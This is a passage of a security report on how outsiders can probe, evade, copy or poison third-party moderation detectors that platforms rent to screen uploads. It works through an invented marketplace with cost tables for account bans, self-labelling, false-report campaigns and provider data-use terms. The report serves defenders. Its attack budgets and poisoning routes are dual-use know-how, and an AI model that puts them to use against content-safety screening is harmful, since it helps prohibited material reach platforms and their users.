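# Poisoning and probing of third-party detectors that screen user uploads

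## How outsourced upload screening works and where attackers can reach it

Many websites check uploads before or shortly after publishing them, looking for nudity, weapons, hate speech and other content that their rules or the law forbid. Some write their own screening software. Others, which this report calls *platforms*, rent screening from an outside company, the *provider*. The platform sends each photo or text to the provider, whose machine-learning model, the *detector*, classifies it. The platform then publishes, blocks or reviews the item according to the result. The person or program that submits content is the *uploader*. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, describes smaller organisations as dependent on such services, with little insight into how they work and exposed to any change in the provider's priorities. The audit focuses on accuracy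 and fairness, but the arrangement also raises a security problem, because the detector processes files from strangers, and some uploaders want it to misclassify what they send.

In this fictional example with invented numbers, an online marketplace screens 100,000 photos a day that sellers post of their goods. The detector is a *shared model*, meaning that one model serves many platforms (here 50, including the marketplace) and may learn from all of them. The provider retrains it every month on 1,000,000 items. The set-up is fairly ordinary. For example, Cloudinary, a company that stores and delivers images for other websites, offers a ready-made workflow in *Moderate UGC images* that screens vendors' photos before they go live.

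### One photo, from upload to decision

When a seller adds a photo of a kitchen knife to a listing, the marketplace stores the photo with the seller's account and sends a request to the screening provider. The request can contain very little besides the image. AWS's *detect-moderation-labels*, the reference page for Amazon's cloud image-screening command, lists no field for the uploader. The inputs it lists are the image (a file of up to 5 MB or a pointer to a copy in Amazon's storage), a minimum confidence for the answer and, optionally, settings for human review.

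The provider returns a list of classes, each with a *score*, the detector's numerical confidence. In AWS's example, a picture of a gun gets 97.3 for both "Weapon Violence" and the broader class "Violence", and the response includes the model's version number. Providers scale their scores differently. AWS's *ModerationLabel* gives a range from 0 to 100, and the response omits every class below 50 unless the platform sets a different threshold. Hive groups alternative classes so that the scores in each group sum to 1. In the example in its *Visual Moderation*, a photo gets 0.88 for a gun in someone's hand and 0.04 for each of the three alternatives. The response format in OpenAI's *Moderations* has a score for each category and a field named "flagged", so the platform receives a verdict along with the scores.

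The platform decides whether to block an upload by comparing its score with a threshold. If the marketplace blocks everything that scores 80 or above and the knife photo scores 62 for weapons, the photo is published. At 85, it would be a *flagged upload*, one that the detector classes as prohibited, rightly or wrongly. Allowed content that the detector flags is a *false positive*, and prohibited content that it lets through is a *false negative*. AWS tells its customers that a lower threshold catches more prohibited content but also flags more harmless content, and suggests that they try several values on their own data. At the marketplace's volume, one false positive per thousand photos would mean about a hundred wrongly flagged listings a day.

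A platform can keep its moderation rules with the screening provider instead of on its own servers. Sightengine's *Image Moderation Workflows* lets a platform write its accept and reject rules in the provider's dashboard, and Stream's *Image Moderation* similarly lets it set an action and a threshold for each category. The provider can then work out the decision as well as the score. By default, Stream screens images in the background to avoid slowing uploads and acts once the analysis is complete, so a photo can appear briefly before it is removed. A platform that wants the verdict first can ask for it in the same request.

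Doubtful cases often go to a person. In AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* the platform has two ways of choosing them, by a range of scores or by random sampling. One sample rule sends a photo to a reviewer if it scores below 98 for "Suggestive" but above 95 for women's swimwear or underwear. The reviewers can be the platform's own staff, a contractor that AWS has vetted, or workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's exchange for small paid tasks. Their findings land in storage that the platform has named, where they change nothing in the detector until somebody trains on them. (Amazon closed this tool to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Rekognition*; existing customers keep it.)

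The *decision* is what the platform finally does with the upload, as far as the uploader can see. It may affect more than the single photo, since OpenAI's *Moderation* guide names action against accounts that submit flagged content as one use of the results. Afterwards, the seller may appeal, other users may report the listing, or a moderator may overrule the detector. All of this is *feedback*, and some providers have a channel for receiving it. Sightengine's *API Reference* lists an endpoint for reporting misclassifications, and Hive's documentation includes a guide to submitting reported posts and users. Having such a channel does not prove that a provider trains on the feedback it receives.

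### What each party can see

In the marketplace example, with a bare request of the AWS type and thresholds on the platform's side, knowledge and records divide as follows.

| Party | Sees | Does not see | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Own photos, the decision, how long it took | Scores, threshold, whether a person reviewed the photo | A list of what passed and what failed |
| Platform | Account and its history, photo, score, decision, appeals | The model's internals, its training data, other platforms' traffic | Photos, accounts, scores, decisions, review results |
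| Provider | Photo, score, which platform sent it, traffic from all 50 platforms, the model and its training data | Who uploaded the photo, what became of it | Model versions, training data, request logs and, if its terms allow, copies of photos |

The split between the second and third rows is a weakness. Suppose one seller submits 500 slightly different versions of the same photo in an afternoon. The marketplace can tell that they came from one account, but not which variations affect the model's output. The provider could find that out, but it receives the 500 images among the 100,000 that the marketplace sends that day, and nothing in the requests links them.

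Some providers do receive information that links uploads to a user. *Types of Submissions* requires platforms to include a user identifier and a post identifier with everything they send to Hive's moderation dashboard. The sample request in Hive's *v2* reference also includes the user's age, and the sample in iLiveData's *Task Submit* includes a user identifier. A random number that stays the same for each account would let the provider count submissions from that account without knowing the user's name.

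Intermediaries, however, can make it harder for a detector's operator to tell where an upload came from. Cloudinary's *Amazon Rekognition AI Moderation* describes how Cloudinary connects Amazon's detector to its own image service. ApyHub's *AI Image Explicit Content Detection API* sends an image to ApyHub's own detector, Microsoft's or Google's, depending on a setting in the request, and again has no field for the uploader. Platforms can supply their own Microsoft or Google credentials. If they don't, Microsoft or Google can presumably identify only the reseller, not the platform or the uploader.

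Hardly anyone outside the provider can inspect the model's internals. *Lost in Moderation* notes that the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms, but not from outside moderation services such as Google's Perspective API. Independent auditors therefore send test content and study the responses, and attackers can do the same.

### Evasion, probing, extraction and poisoning

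*Evasion* means getting prohibited content past a detector without changing the detector. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. It also describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts, which used simple image edits such as cropping and blurring rather than the optimisation methods common in the research literature. In a case closer to the marketplace, ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states' workforce agencies used to verify people claiming benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020.

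*Probing* means submitting content and using the resulting decisions to learn how the detector behaves. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive the model's scores from those who receive only the final class and so have a harder task. The knife seller's task is harder still, because the decision depends on a threshold the seller does not know and perhaps on a reviewer. But anyone who can open a customer account with the same provider gets the scores.

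An attacker who collects enough of a detector's answers can train a copy of it, which is called *model extraction*. (The institute's glossary uses the term more broadly, for any attack that recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters.) Bursztein (2018), writing about Google's defences against abuse in *Attacks against machine learning*, explains that an attacker with a copy of a spam filter can use it to optimise attacks on the original out of the defender's sight. Researchers have trained a stand-in for the email protection of the security company Proofpoint and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration, not an attack in the wild.

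The three attacks described so far leave the detector unchanged, but *poisoning* changes its behaviour by placing chosen items or labels in its training data. A *label* is the class recorded for a training item. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse overall. Targeted poisoning makes it misclassify particular items, such as the photos of one line of counterfeit watches. Backdoor poisoning teaches it to connect a pattern the attacker chose with a class, so that any later photo containing the pattern gets that class.

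The error can go in either direction. Bursztein reports that spammers marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter in their favour, in at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He also describes people reporting legitimate content out of revenge or to hurt a competitor, and he counts this as data poisoning too. That definition is slightly too broad, because false reports poison a detector only when they are used as training labels. If they just take down a rival's listing, the attacker has abused the reporting tool but hasn't changed the detector.

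The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered. For the marketplace's detector, 1% would be 10,000 items. The attacker might have to upload many more than that, because the attacker does not choose which uploads the provider trains on. If all 50 platforms each sent about 3 million photos a month, as the marketplace does, and the provider drew its million training items at random from that total of roughly 150 million, only about one upload in 150 would be included. A rate of 1% would then take some 1.5 million uploads. If the provider trained mainly on disputed cases, a much smaller number of well-chosen appeals might be enough.

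### Reading the detector and writing to it

Outsiders can reach the detector in two ways. They can observe its decisions, which helps with probing, evasion and extraction, or they can change its behavior through its training data, which is poisoning.

To probe a detector by reading its decisions, an attacker needs an account and some patience. A platform can make probing slower and less informative, but it cannot prevent it completely, because a seller whose photo appears in the listing knows that the photo passed. The attacker gets results immediately, and they may also apply to the provider's other customers, at least those with similar thresholds.

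Poisoning a detector takes more steps than probing it. The photo or report must reach the provider, which must keep it and select it for training. A person or system must give it a label that suits the attacker, and the retrained model must pass any tests required before release. (Bursztein recommends testing with a *golden set*, a protected and carefully labelled test set that every new model must get right.) Getting a suitable label is usually the hardest step, because an uploader controls the content but not the class the provider records for it. The literature calls poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe a close parallel in antivirus work, where attackers can submit files to a shared threat database but outside tools label them. Reports and appeals loosen the restriction because they are statements about the label.

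Uploads cannot poison a detector if the provider never updates its model or updates it only with data from elsewhere. Whether this is true of a given provider depends partly on its data-use terms. A provider that doesn't train on uploads may still buy or scrape a poisoned dataset, since Cinà and colleagues treat any data collection from untrusted sources as a point of entry. But a seller's marketplace account doesn't help with that kind of poisoning, so the seller can use it only to probe the detector.

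Where attackers can both poison the training data and probe the detector, each attack helps the other. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the content that the finished model classifies. On an upload platform, one seller account can supply both by uploading one batch of photos before the monthly retraining and another after it. Attackers can also probe each new release to see whether their earlier uploads had any effect. But retraining also sets them back, because it moves the boundary between allowed and prohibited content and makes some of what they learned about the old model out of date.

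## What a platform's decisions reveal about the detector

The most obvious signal to an uploader is whether the photo appears in the listing. If the marketplace blocks the photo, it may also give a reason, as the law in some places requires. A seller learns very little from "This photo breaks our rules", but can learn from "weapons" which class's score crossed the threshold.

The delay between an upload and its block is a weaker signal. A block within a second or two almost certainly came from software, and one that arrives the next morning probably came from a reviewer or followed another user's report. But a late block can also come from software alone, because a platform may screen photos in the background after they appear, and a busy server can delay any decision.

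A seller can learn more from an appeal than from the original decision, though an appeal takes longer. If the marketplace restores the photo, someone there probably looked at it and disagreed with the detector's result, so the seller has found a false positive. If the marketplace rejects the appeal, the seller learns that its staff apply the rule the same way the detector does.

All these signals reflect both the detector and the platform's own rules. A platform with a threshold of 50 would have blocked the knife photo that the marketplace published. The seller therefore learns about the marketplace's screening process as a whole, which is enough for someone who only wants to get a photo published there, but less useful to someone who wants to understand the detector and use that knowledge elsewhere.

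### How much one answer tells

In information theory, a yes or no carries 1 bit if both were equally likely beforehand, and an answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. A platform's decision therefore carries at most 1 bit if the visible outcomes are "published" and "blocked", and at most 1.6 bits if "sent to review" is a third. A five-level score carries at most 2.3 bits. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) tested a commercial nudity detector with such a score, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". A score between 0 and 1 with two decimals can carry up to 6.7 bits.

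These figures are upper limits. If the platform blocks a share p of the uploads, a decision carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which is 1 bit when p is one half but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. A seller of ordinary saucepans learns almost nothing from each published photo, because the decision was predictable. Somebody probing the detector learns most from photos close to the threshold, but the detector will flag about half of those, which puts the account at risk. Debenedetti and colleagues count two bits per flagged upload, because each flagged upload is accompanied on average by one unflagged upload, and each of the two gives one bit.

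Exposed scores remove much of this difficulty, and they help more than the count of bits suggests. Suppose a seller changes the background of the knife photo and the score falls from 62 to 58. The marketplace publishes both versions, so the seller learns nothing about the effect of the change. A seller who could see the scores would know that the new background lowers the score, and roughly by how much, without coming near the threshold. The response also usually includes scores for several classes.

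Researchers trained a stand-in model to imitate Proofpoint's email filter, using scores that the filter leaked. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), the filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it scanned, so the researchers could collect training data by sending many emails. Without the leak, they would have had to work from how the filter visibly treated each email. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would return scores to the people it screens, though moderation services do return them to their customers.

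### What probing costs

Researchers call each item sent to a model a query, and most papers on evasion count how many queries an attack needs. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure where the model exists to catch prohibited content, because a flagged query can cost the attacker an account. They propose a different one:

cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × penalty

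The base cost includes bandwidth, storage and any throttling of heavy users. The penalty is whatever the platform does to people who submit prohibited content.

In a hypothetical case, an attacker submits 400 photos at a base cost of $0.01 each, and the detector flags 80 of them. The marketplace closes an account after three flags, and a new account costs $2. The detector's provider closes no accounts on its API, the interface that customers' software uses to send photos and receive scores.

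| | Through the marketplace | Through the provider's API |
|---|---|---|
| 400 photos at $0.01 | $4 | $4 |
| 80 flags | 27 accounts at $2 = $54 | $0 |
| Total | $58 | $4 |

On the marketplace, account closures make up 93% of the cost, so the price of an account matters far more than the price of an upload. The example also favors the attacker by assuming a low flag rate. In the existing attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on a standard image classifier, 50% to 84% of queries were flagged. If the detector flagged half of the 400 photos, the attacker would need 67 accounts and $138.

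Platforms seldom publish all the values the formula needs, but some publish their penalties. In 2023 Meta barred users from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, with stronger penalties after that. On that basis, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that an attacker could make at least a thousand times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones from a single account. Their attack on the commercial nudity detector typically needed 79 flagged queries per image to succeed, compared with 172 for an older method. They calculated that this would require 12 accounts instead of 25. The calculation treats a one-day ban as the loss of the account, so an attacker who waited out the bans would need fewer.

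Unflagged uploads also use up an attacker's accounts or time. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that some attacks designed to avoid flags make around a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. X allowed 2,400 posts per account per day. If it suspended accounts after ten violations, the hundred flags would use up ten accounts, but the million unflagged posts would take about 400 accounts to finish in a day, or one account more than a year. When Salmani and colleagues designed attacks to reduce the combined cost of flagged and unflagged queries, the total fell by up to 40% in some settings, so a platform should expect that later research may lower any published cost of evasion.

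### The attacker as a customer

The right-hand column of the table is more worrying for a provider. A social network can count a nude photo against the person who posted it, but a provider cannot treat prohibited content as suspicious, because honest platforms routinely send such content and pay the provider to detect it. The nudity detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested cost the same for every query, whatever the photo showed.

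If the detector flags 1% of the marketplace's photos, the marketplace sends the provider 1,000 flagged photos a day, and 50 platforms of that size send 50,000, so an attacker's 80 would not stand out. A rule that suspended customers for sending prohibited content would first suspend honest platforms with serious abuse problems, which need the service most.

An attacker can skip the marketplace and open an account with the detector's provider. This requires knowing which provider the marketplace uses and passing the provider's checks on new customers. The attacker then sees the detector's scores instead of the marketplace's decisions, but still doesn't learn the marketplace's threshold, its other rules or how its reviewers judge doubtful photos. Closing the attacker's marketplace accounts helps protect that information, but it doesn't protect the detector, because the attacker can still query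 it through the provider.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, also set out to stop an attacker with an ordinary subscription. They assume that the provider sees every query along with the account, network address and time, but still can't reliably separate copying from heavy honest use, because volumes and content overlap. Providers that block suspicious accounts have to be cautious to avoid cutting off honest customers, so they miss some attackers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes copying as many individually plausible queries whose pattern may become visible only over a longer stretch of traffic, which query monitoring can examine.

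Attackers do open accounts in bulk. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that coordinated campaigns tried to reproduce the abilities of its language model, Claude, through more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts. A general-purpose language model is a much bigger target than an image detector, so the total doesn't indicate what a moderation provider should expect. The average is more useful. Each account had fewer than 700 interactions, which is small next to the 100,000 photos the marketplace sends each day.

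### Copying the detector

Model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, is the most ambitious use of a customer account. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the research to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, who copied decision trees, linear models and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries. An accurate copy gives correct answers, while a faithful one gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Accuracy is enough for someone who wants a cheap detector, but someone trying to get prohibited photos past this particular detector needs a faithful copy because they want to exploit its mistakes.

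Scores make a detector easier to copy because they cover every class, while a label gives only the top one. Wang and colleagues describe training on full scores as far more efficient than training on labels. Labels alone can still be enough with more queries, according to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026).

*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports making cheap copies of two moderation models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. After 1,800 queries costing $2.16, the copy of Clarifai's nudity detector agreed with the original on 95.1% of test images. The copy of its broader moderation service reached 85.1% agreement after 960 queries costing $1.15. Two models that Microsoft's cloud service had trained for the researchers were harder to copy, with 47% agreement for traffic signs after 4,000 queries and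 50% for flowers after 1,500. These percentages aren't really comparable, because the flower dataset has 102 classes and a copy of a detector with only a few classes will agree with it fairly often by luck.

The detector's answers were bought at a low price, but the copy depended on more than those answers. With 1,080 queries to the nudity detector, agreement between the copy and the detector ranged from 50% to 91.5%, depending on how Zhao and colleagues had prepared the copy beforehand on unlabelled images. An average over ordinary test images also doesn't show that the copy matches the detector on photos near the threshold, which matter most for evasion. There is some evidence that a copy can match the original often enough for evasion to work. In laboratory tests on small public image sets, most images altered to fool the copy also fooled the original once the alterations were strong enough.

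In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that the threat from model extraction is often exaggerated. Their experiments suggest that success depends mainly on whether the attacker already has images like the model's training images, and much less on how cleverly the attacker chooses queries. An attacker who has such images is using the model to label them, and human labellers may be cheaper. They calculate that labelling a standard set of 60,000 images costs $2,000 to $2,400. One known method needs no images from the attacker but takes about 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At Clarifai's price of $1.20 per thousand, those queries would cost $24,000. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images, by contrast, could pay up to $0.80 per query and still break even.

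This argument works well for theft but less well for evasion. Shafran and colleagues deliberately exclude copies made for fidelity from their comparison. Someone who sells counterfeit watches already has plenty of photos of them, and no labelling firm can tell the seller where the provider's detector goes wrong. The seller also needs a copy that works well only on watches, not on everything the provider screens.

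Copying the detector through a platform would cost far more, because the attacker has to collect flagged examples as well as unflagged ones, as Debenedetti and colleagues note. At the invented marketplace's prices, 1,800 uploads with half of them flagged would use up 300 accounts and cost $618. The attacker would still get only decisions, without scores.

There is little evidence on how well providers resist copying of their models, and it is getting old. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) compared commercial services that recognise emotions in faces over several years and found no clear trend in how easy they were to copy. It tentatively concluded that most providers had no specific defence. Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion recognition service for reasons unrelated to copying.

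### How well probing works in practice

Published success rates can overstate how easily an uploader could evade a detector of prohibited content. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reported fooling Google's commercial image service despite limited queries and incomplete scores. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a 91% success rate against the same service with about three queries per image. But the 2022 figure counts any change in the top label as a success, even from one harmless label to another, whereas an uploader of prohibited content needs the detector to stop classifying the photo as prohibited.

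Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, found that attacks work less well through a cloud service than papers report. Most researchers test attacks on a model running on their own computer and alter the exact input it receives. A real service receives a compressed file and resizes it, which can destroy small alterations. Some published attacks also relied on pixel values that no valid image can contain. Wu and colleagues ran three well-known attacks on 1,000 images, and two did markedly worse through the cloud service than on a local model. The third succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting. Real services are also slow, taking half a second to two seconds per query. At that speed, 1,000 queries for a single image take 8 to 33 minutes, and they cost about a dollar.

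The cloud service in these tests appears to be DeepAPI, which Wu and colleagues built around well-known public models, so the experiment measures what compression and resizing do to an attack rather than how well any commercial provider's defences work. Still, Debenedetti and colleagues had a similar experience with a commercial nudity detector. It was much harder to evade than their laboratory models, presumably because ordinary image files can't hold very fine changes. The alterations that worked were noticeable. Their test used 200 images, while the few earlier attacks on commercial systems had typically used three to five because queries cost money.

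Eykholt and colleagues dispute another assumption, that attackers can query a model as often as they like with nobody watching. In their test on small images, an attack without inside knowledge needed an average of 63 queries to fool an ordinary model and 72 to fool one trained to resist. Each query was nearly identical to the last and followed it quickly, which makes the queries easy to notice. The researchers also reviewed four cases from outside the academic literature, including Proofpoint's, and in every one the attackers had found a way to query the model without limit.

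This is reassuring for the marketplace, because a seller who posts 63 near-copies of one photo is conspicuous and soon needs new accounts if the detector flags many of them. It is much less reassuring for the provider, whose API lets anyone who pays make almost unlimited queries. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that earlier attacks of this kind on real systems used such an API, apparently with nobody monitoring the queries for prohibited content, so the attacks' success rates may not apply to a provider that does monitor them.

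## How uploads, reports and appeals reach the training data

A seller's influence on the detector's training depends on how a photo reaches the training data. The table compares six paths for the invented marketplace, whose provider retrains a shared model every month. A real provider may use all of these paths or none.

| Path | Who chooses the content | Who chooses the label | Delay and checks | Reach |
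|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored uploads that people label | Uploader | Provider's labellers | Selection, labelling, monthly retraining, release tests | All 50 platforms |
| Stored uploads that software labels | Uploader | A detector, whose answers the uploader may be able to predict | Monthly retraining and release tests, often no human check | All 50 platforms |
| Moderators' corrections | Uploader | Platform's staff | Staff review, then retraining | All 50, if the provider trains the shared model on them |
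| User reports | The person whose upload others report | The reporters, unless a moderator checks | Removal may take minutes; training waits for the next release | One platform at first, all 50 if removals become labels |
| Appeals | Uploader | The moderator who decides the appeal | Staff review, then retraining | One platform at first, all 50 if results become labels |
| Lists of known files | Whoever posts the file | Whoever runs the list | Can take effect within a minute, without retraining | Every platform that uses the list |

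### What the provider may keep

Under its service terms of May 2026, AWS may store what customers send to Rekognition, the service behind its image-screening command, and use it to develop and improve Rekognition. AWS may also use any of this content that isn't personal data to improve other AI technology of its own and its affiliates. Customers accept this by default. According to the edition of AWS's *AI services opt-out policies* for its Chinese regions, improvement includes model training, debugging and performance evaluation.

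The clause gives AWS permission without committing it to anything. It doesn't specify what share of the photos AWS stores, how AWS picks them, who labels them or how long AWS keeps them. An outsider therefore can't tell from the clause whether uploads influence Rekognition, or how many it would take.

A customer can switch this use off for its whole AWS organisation. AWS's *Opt out of use of your content for service improvement* describes a single setting that covers current and future services on the opt-out list. Opting out also deletes the copies a service had stored for improvement, according to the European edition of AWS's *AI services opt-out policies*. But deleting a copy does not retrain a model AWS has already trained on it.

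The seller has no part in this choice. AWS makes its customers responsible for giving their users a legally adequate privacy notice and obtaining any necessary consent, so the seller may learn from the marketplace's privacy notice that photos can go into training, and an attacker deciding whether to try poisoning can read the same notice.

Opting out gives a platform limited protection. The marketplace's uploads no longer reach the training data, but the marketplace still uses a model that learns from the other 49 platforms. Opt-outs can also make poisoning easier. If every platform except one opted out and the provider still drew a million training items a month from customers' uploads, it would draw them from 3 million photos instead of 150 million, and about one upload in three would end up in the training data. An attacker on the remaining platform could then reach a poisoning rate of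 1% with 30,000 uploads instead of 1.5 million. The provider should therefore take fewer items from uploads and find the rest elsewhere.

Microsoft has the opposite default. In *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety*, as of November 2025, it states that it does not use customers' inputs to train, retrain or improve the models of its text and image screening service. (The product's page is now titled *Foundry Safety*.) In June 2026 Microsoft gave a similar assurance about the prompts and outputs of language models it hosts for customers. Content Safety screens these prompts and outputs if the customer has filtering on.

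Microsoft makes an exception for what it calls Sample Content. Customers may choose to send real examples from their own traffic, with or without severity levels. Microsoft's engineers and data scientists review these by hand and may use them to build, improve and validate the models. If a customer later withdraws consent, Microsoft deletes the samples but may keep the improvements it made with them. Microsoft's answer of "No" when asked whether it trains on customer data is therefore true of ordinary traffic but not of Sample Content. Microsoft also gives customers an email address for reporting harmful content that the service failed to block, but it doesn't specify whether it uses those reports in training.

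If the marketplace uses Rekognition, any photo an attacker uploads may join the stored content unless the marketplace has opted out. If it uses Content Safety, someone at the marketplace has to select the photo and send it to Microsoft, where a person will look at it. The marketplace could unknowingly include an attacker's photos in a batch of wrongly flagged listings, but this is a slow and unreliable way to poison a detector.

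### Labels from people and labels from software

A stored photo can't be used to train this kind of classifier until it has a label. Human labellers are the safest source of labels, but they are expensive. At the rates Shafran and colleagues used for ordinary image labelling, labelling a million items a month would cost $33,000 to $40,000 a month, and moderation labels may well cost more because they require judgement about rules. Providers therefore have good reason to automate some of the labelling.

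The cheapest software for labeling uploads is the detector itself. The provider runs it on stored uploads and uses its high-confidence results as labels, perhaps "prohibited" for scores above 95 and "allowed" for scores below 5. This rule keeps the kitchen knife that scored 62 out of the training data. However, a photo of a counterfeit watch that scores 3 goes in as "allowed", even though the detector is supposed to catch counterfeits.

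Self-labelling can therefore turn evasion into poisoning. If an uploader finds a way to get very low scores for prohibited photos, the photos are recorded with the wrong label, and the uploader doesn't have to report or appeal anything. The next model then trains on examples that repeat the old model's mistake. An uploader who also has a customer account with the provider and sees the scores can predict the label before the photo reaches the marketplace. With random selection the effect would be small, because 600 such photos would add only about four items to the million. It would be larger if the provider deliberately collected photos of watches that month, perhaps to improve that category.

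Labels can also come from a different detector. The ad blocker Adblock Plus developed Sentinel, a model that finds ads in screenshots of Facebook. According to *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2019), the project collected screenshots from volunteers and labelled the ads in them with filter lists, the lists of page-code patterns and addresses that ad blockers already used. Facebook was regularly changing its page code to get ads past such lists. Any ad the lists missed would presumably have entered the training data as ordinary content, so Facebook could have influenced the model's labels without contributing any screenshots.

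Two detectors that must agree are harder to mislead than one if they make different mistakes, but detectors trained on similar public images may make the same ones. A provider also can't freely use a competitor's detector to label training data. AWS, for example, forbids customers to use its AI services for the express purpose of generating content to train an AI model, unless the particular service permits it.

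Human checking has limits too. Tramèr and colleagues point out that Sentinel's developer could not tell a volunteer's genuine screenshot from one made to corrupt the training. A proposed filter-list rule is much easier to vet, because a maintainer can read it and see what it would block. A labeller can confirm that a photo shows a watch, but cannot tell what a model will learn from it. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this poisoning risk, since their experiments concern attacks on a finished model.

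### Corrections from the platform

When a moderator at the marketplace overrules the detector, they are judging whether the photo breaks the marketplace's rules, not what it shows. The correction is therefore an imperfect training label, even though a person has examined the photo, the detector appears to have made a mistake, and the provider didn't have to pay for the review.

Suppose the detector correctly flags a hunting knife as a weapon, but the moderator publishes the listing because the marketplace allows hunting knives. If the provider records the correction as "not a weapon", the next version of the shared model will be slightly less likely to flag knives on all 50 platforms, including one for schoolchildren. This can happen without an attack, but an attacker can also exploit it by choosing a platform with looser rules and letting its honest moderators produce the labels. Providers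 can reduce the problem by asking moderators to record separately whether the classification was wrong and whether the platform permits the item.

Corrections also tend to reach the provider without a record of which account they came from. If 40 corrected watch photos come from one seller, the marketplace can see that in its account records. A provider that receives only the photos and new labels sees what look like 40 independent mistakes by its detector, and so a good reason to change it. To notice the pattern and limit how many examples any one account can contribute, the provider needs at least a stable code for each account.

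The exposure is greatest when the attacker is a customer. Someone who opens an account with the provider can send a photo and then report the answer as a misclassification, and so supplies both the content and the label. In Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, the planned attack depends on exactly this kind of access. The researchers worked with a commercial classifier that sorts texts into subjective and objective and allows 1,000 free calls a day. They trained a copy of it on 1,107 texts, most of which they had selected because an earlier copy was unsure about them. The copy disagreed with the original on about 19% of the test texts, compared with 31% when the researchers selected texts at random. (The test used only 100 texts, so these percentages are rough.)

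Shi and colleagues then considered an attacker who uses such a copy to decide which examples to mislabel and supplies them for the classifier's retraining. It is doubtful that the attacker could supply them through ordinary screening requests, which contain a photo and no label. The copy would help the attacker choose content but wouldn't get the wrong labels accepted. An open channel for corrections would let them in unless the provider checks what it receives. Microsoft's manual review of Sample Content is one such check, and its project managers tell customers how to send the samples, so Microsoft at least knows who sent them.

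### User reports

In the best-known attempts to influence a classifier through feedback, spammers ran campaigns in 2017 and 2018 to report spam to Gmail as "not spam". Bursztein attributes such attempts to some of the most advanced spam groups. A person normally needs an account that received an email to report it this way, so the spammers presumably controlled a great many accounts, which they had created or taken over.

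Bursztein doesn't say how many reports there were or whether any of the attempts changed the filter. The episode is good evidence that attackers will attempt mass reporting and that Google could recognise at least some of it, but not that the method works. It could work in principle, since Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a smaller filter, SpamBayes, useless with access to 1% of its training messages. Unlike a moderation provider, though, Google ran both the mailboxes and the filter, so it could examine the accounts behind the reports.

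Bursztein calls this attack model skewing, because it shifts the boundary between what the classifier accepts and rejects. He distinguishes it from feedback weaponisation, in which people use reports or ratings to get legitimate content treated as abusive. In 2017, for example, a group on the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to get rid of a competitor.

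A spammer who skews a filter wants a lasting change that helps future messages, and must wait until the model is retrained. A seller who reports a rival's listing wants it removed immediately and may not care whether the report is ever used to train the detector. Opting out of training does not protect the rival, because the report can get the listing removed without being used as training data.

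False reports can also poison the training data if the platform acts on them too automatically. Suppose the marketplace hides any listing after five reports and sends hidden listings to the provider as examples of prohibited content. At the invented price of $2 per account, a seller could buy five accounts for $10 and report 200 of a competitor's legitimate listings from each one. This would hide all 200 listings and mislabel them as prohibited until someone at the marketplace noticed that the same five accounts had reported them all.

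If a moderator looks at each listing before the marketplace hides it, the same campaign may have the opposite effect on the detector. The moderator rejects the reports, and the provider receives 200 correctly labelled photos of the competitor's goods. The campaign then mainly burdens the moderators, who have 200 extra cases to review. Bursztein recommends never connecting reports directly to penalties, and instead first assessing whether a report is authentic and combining it with other signals. He also warns against weighting user-reported errors too heavily in training.

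Suspicious activity that appears to help someone can be just as hard to trace. Bursztein has seen many cases in which attackers added fake engagement, such as likes, to legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get Google to punish an innocent user. If 30 new accounts report that the detector wrongly blocked a seller's photos, the marketplace can reasonably discard those reports, but it shouldn't assume that the seller arranged them.

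### Appeals

An appeal gives the uploader more influence over the label than an ordinary upload does. The uploader picks the photo, decides when to appeal and can usually argue that the detector was wrong. The moderator still makes the decision, but hears only the uploader's side.

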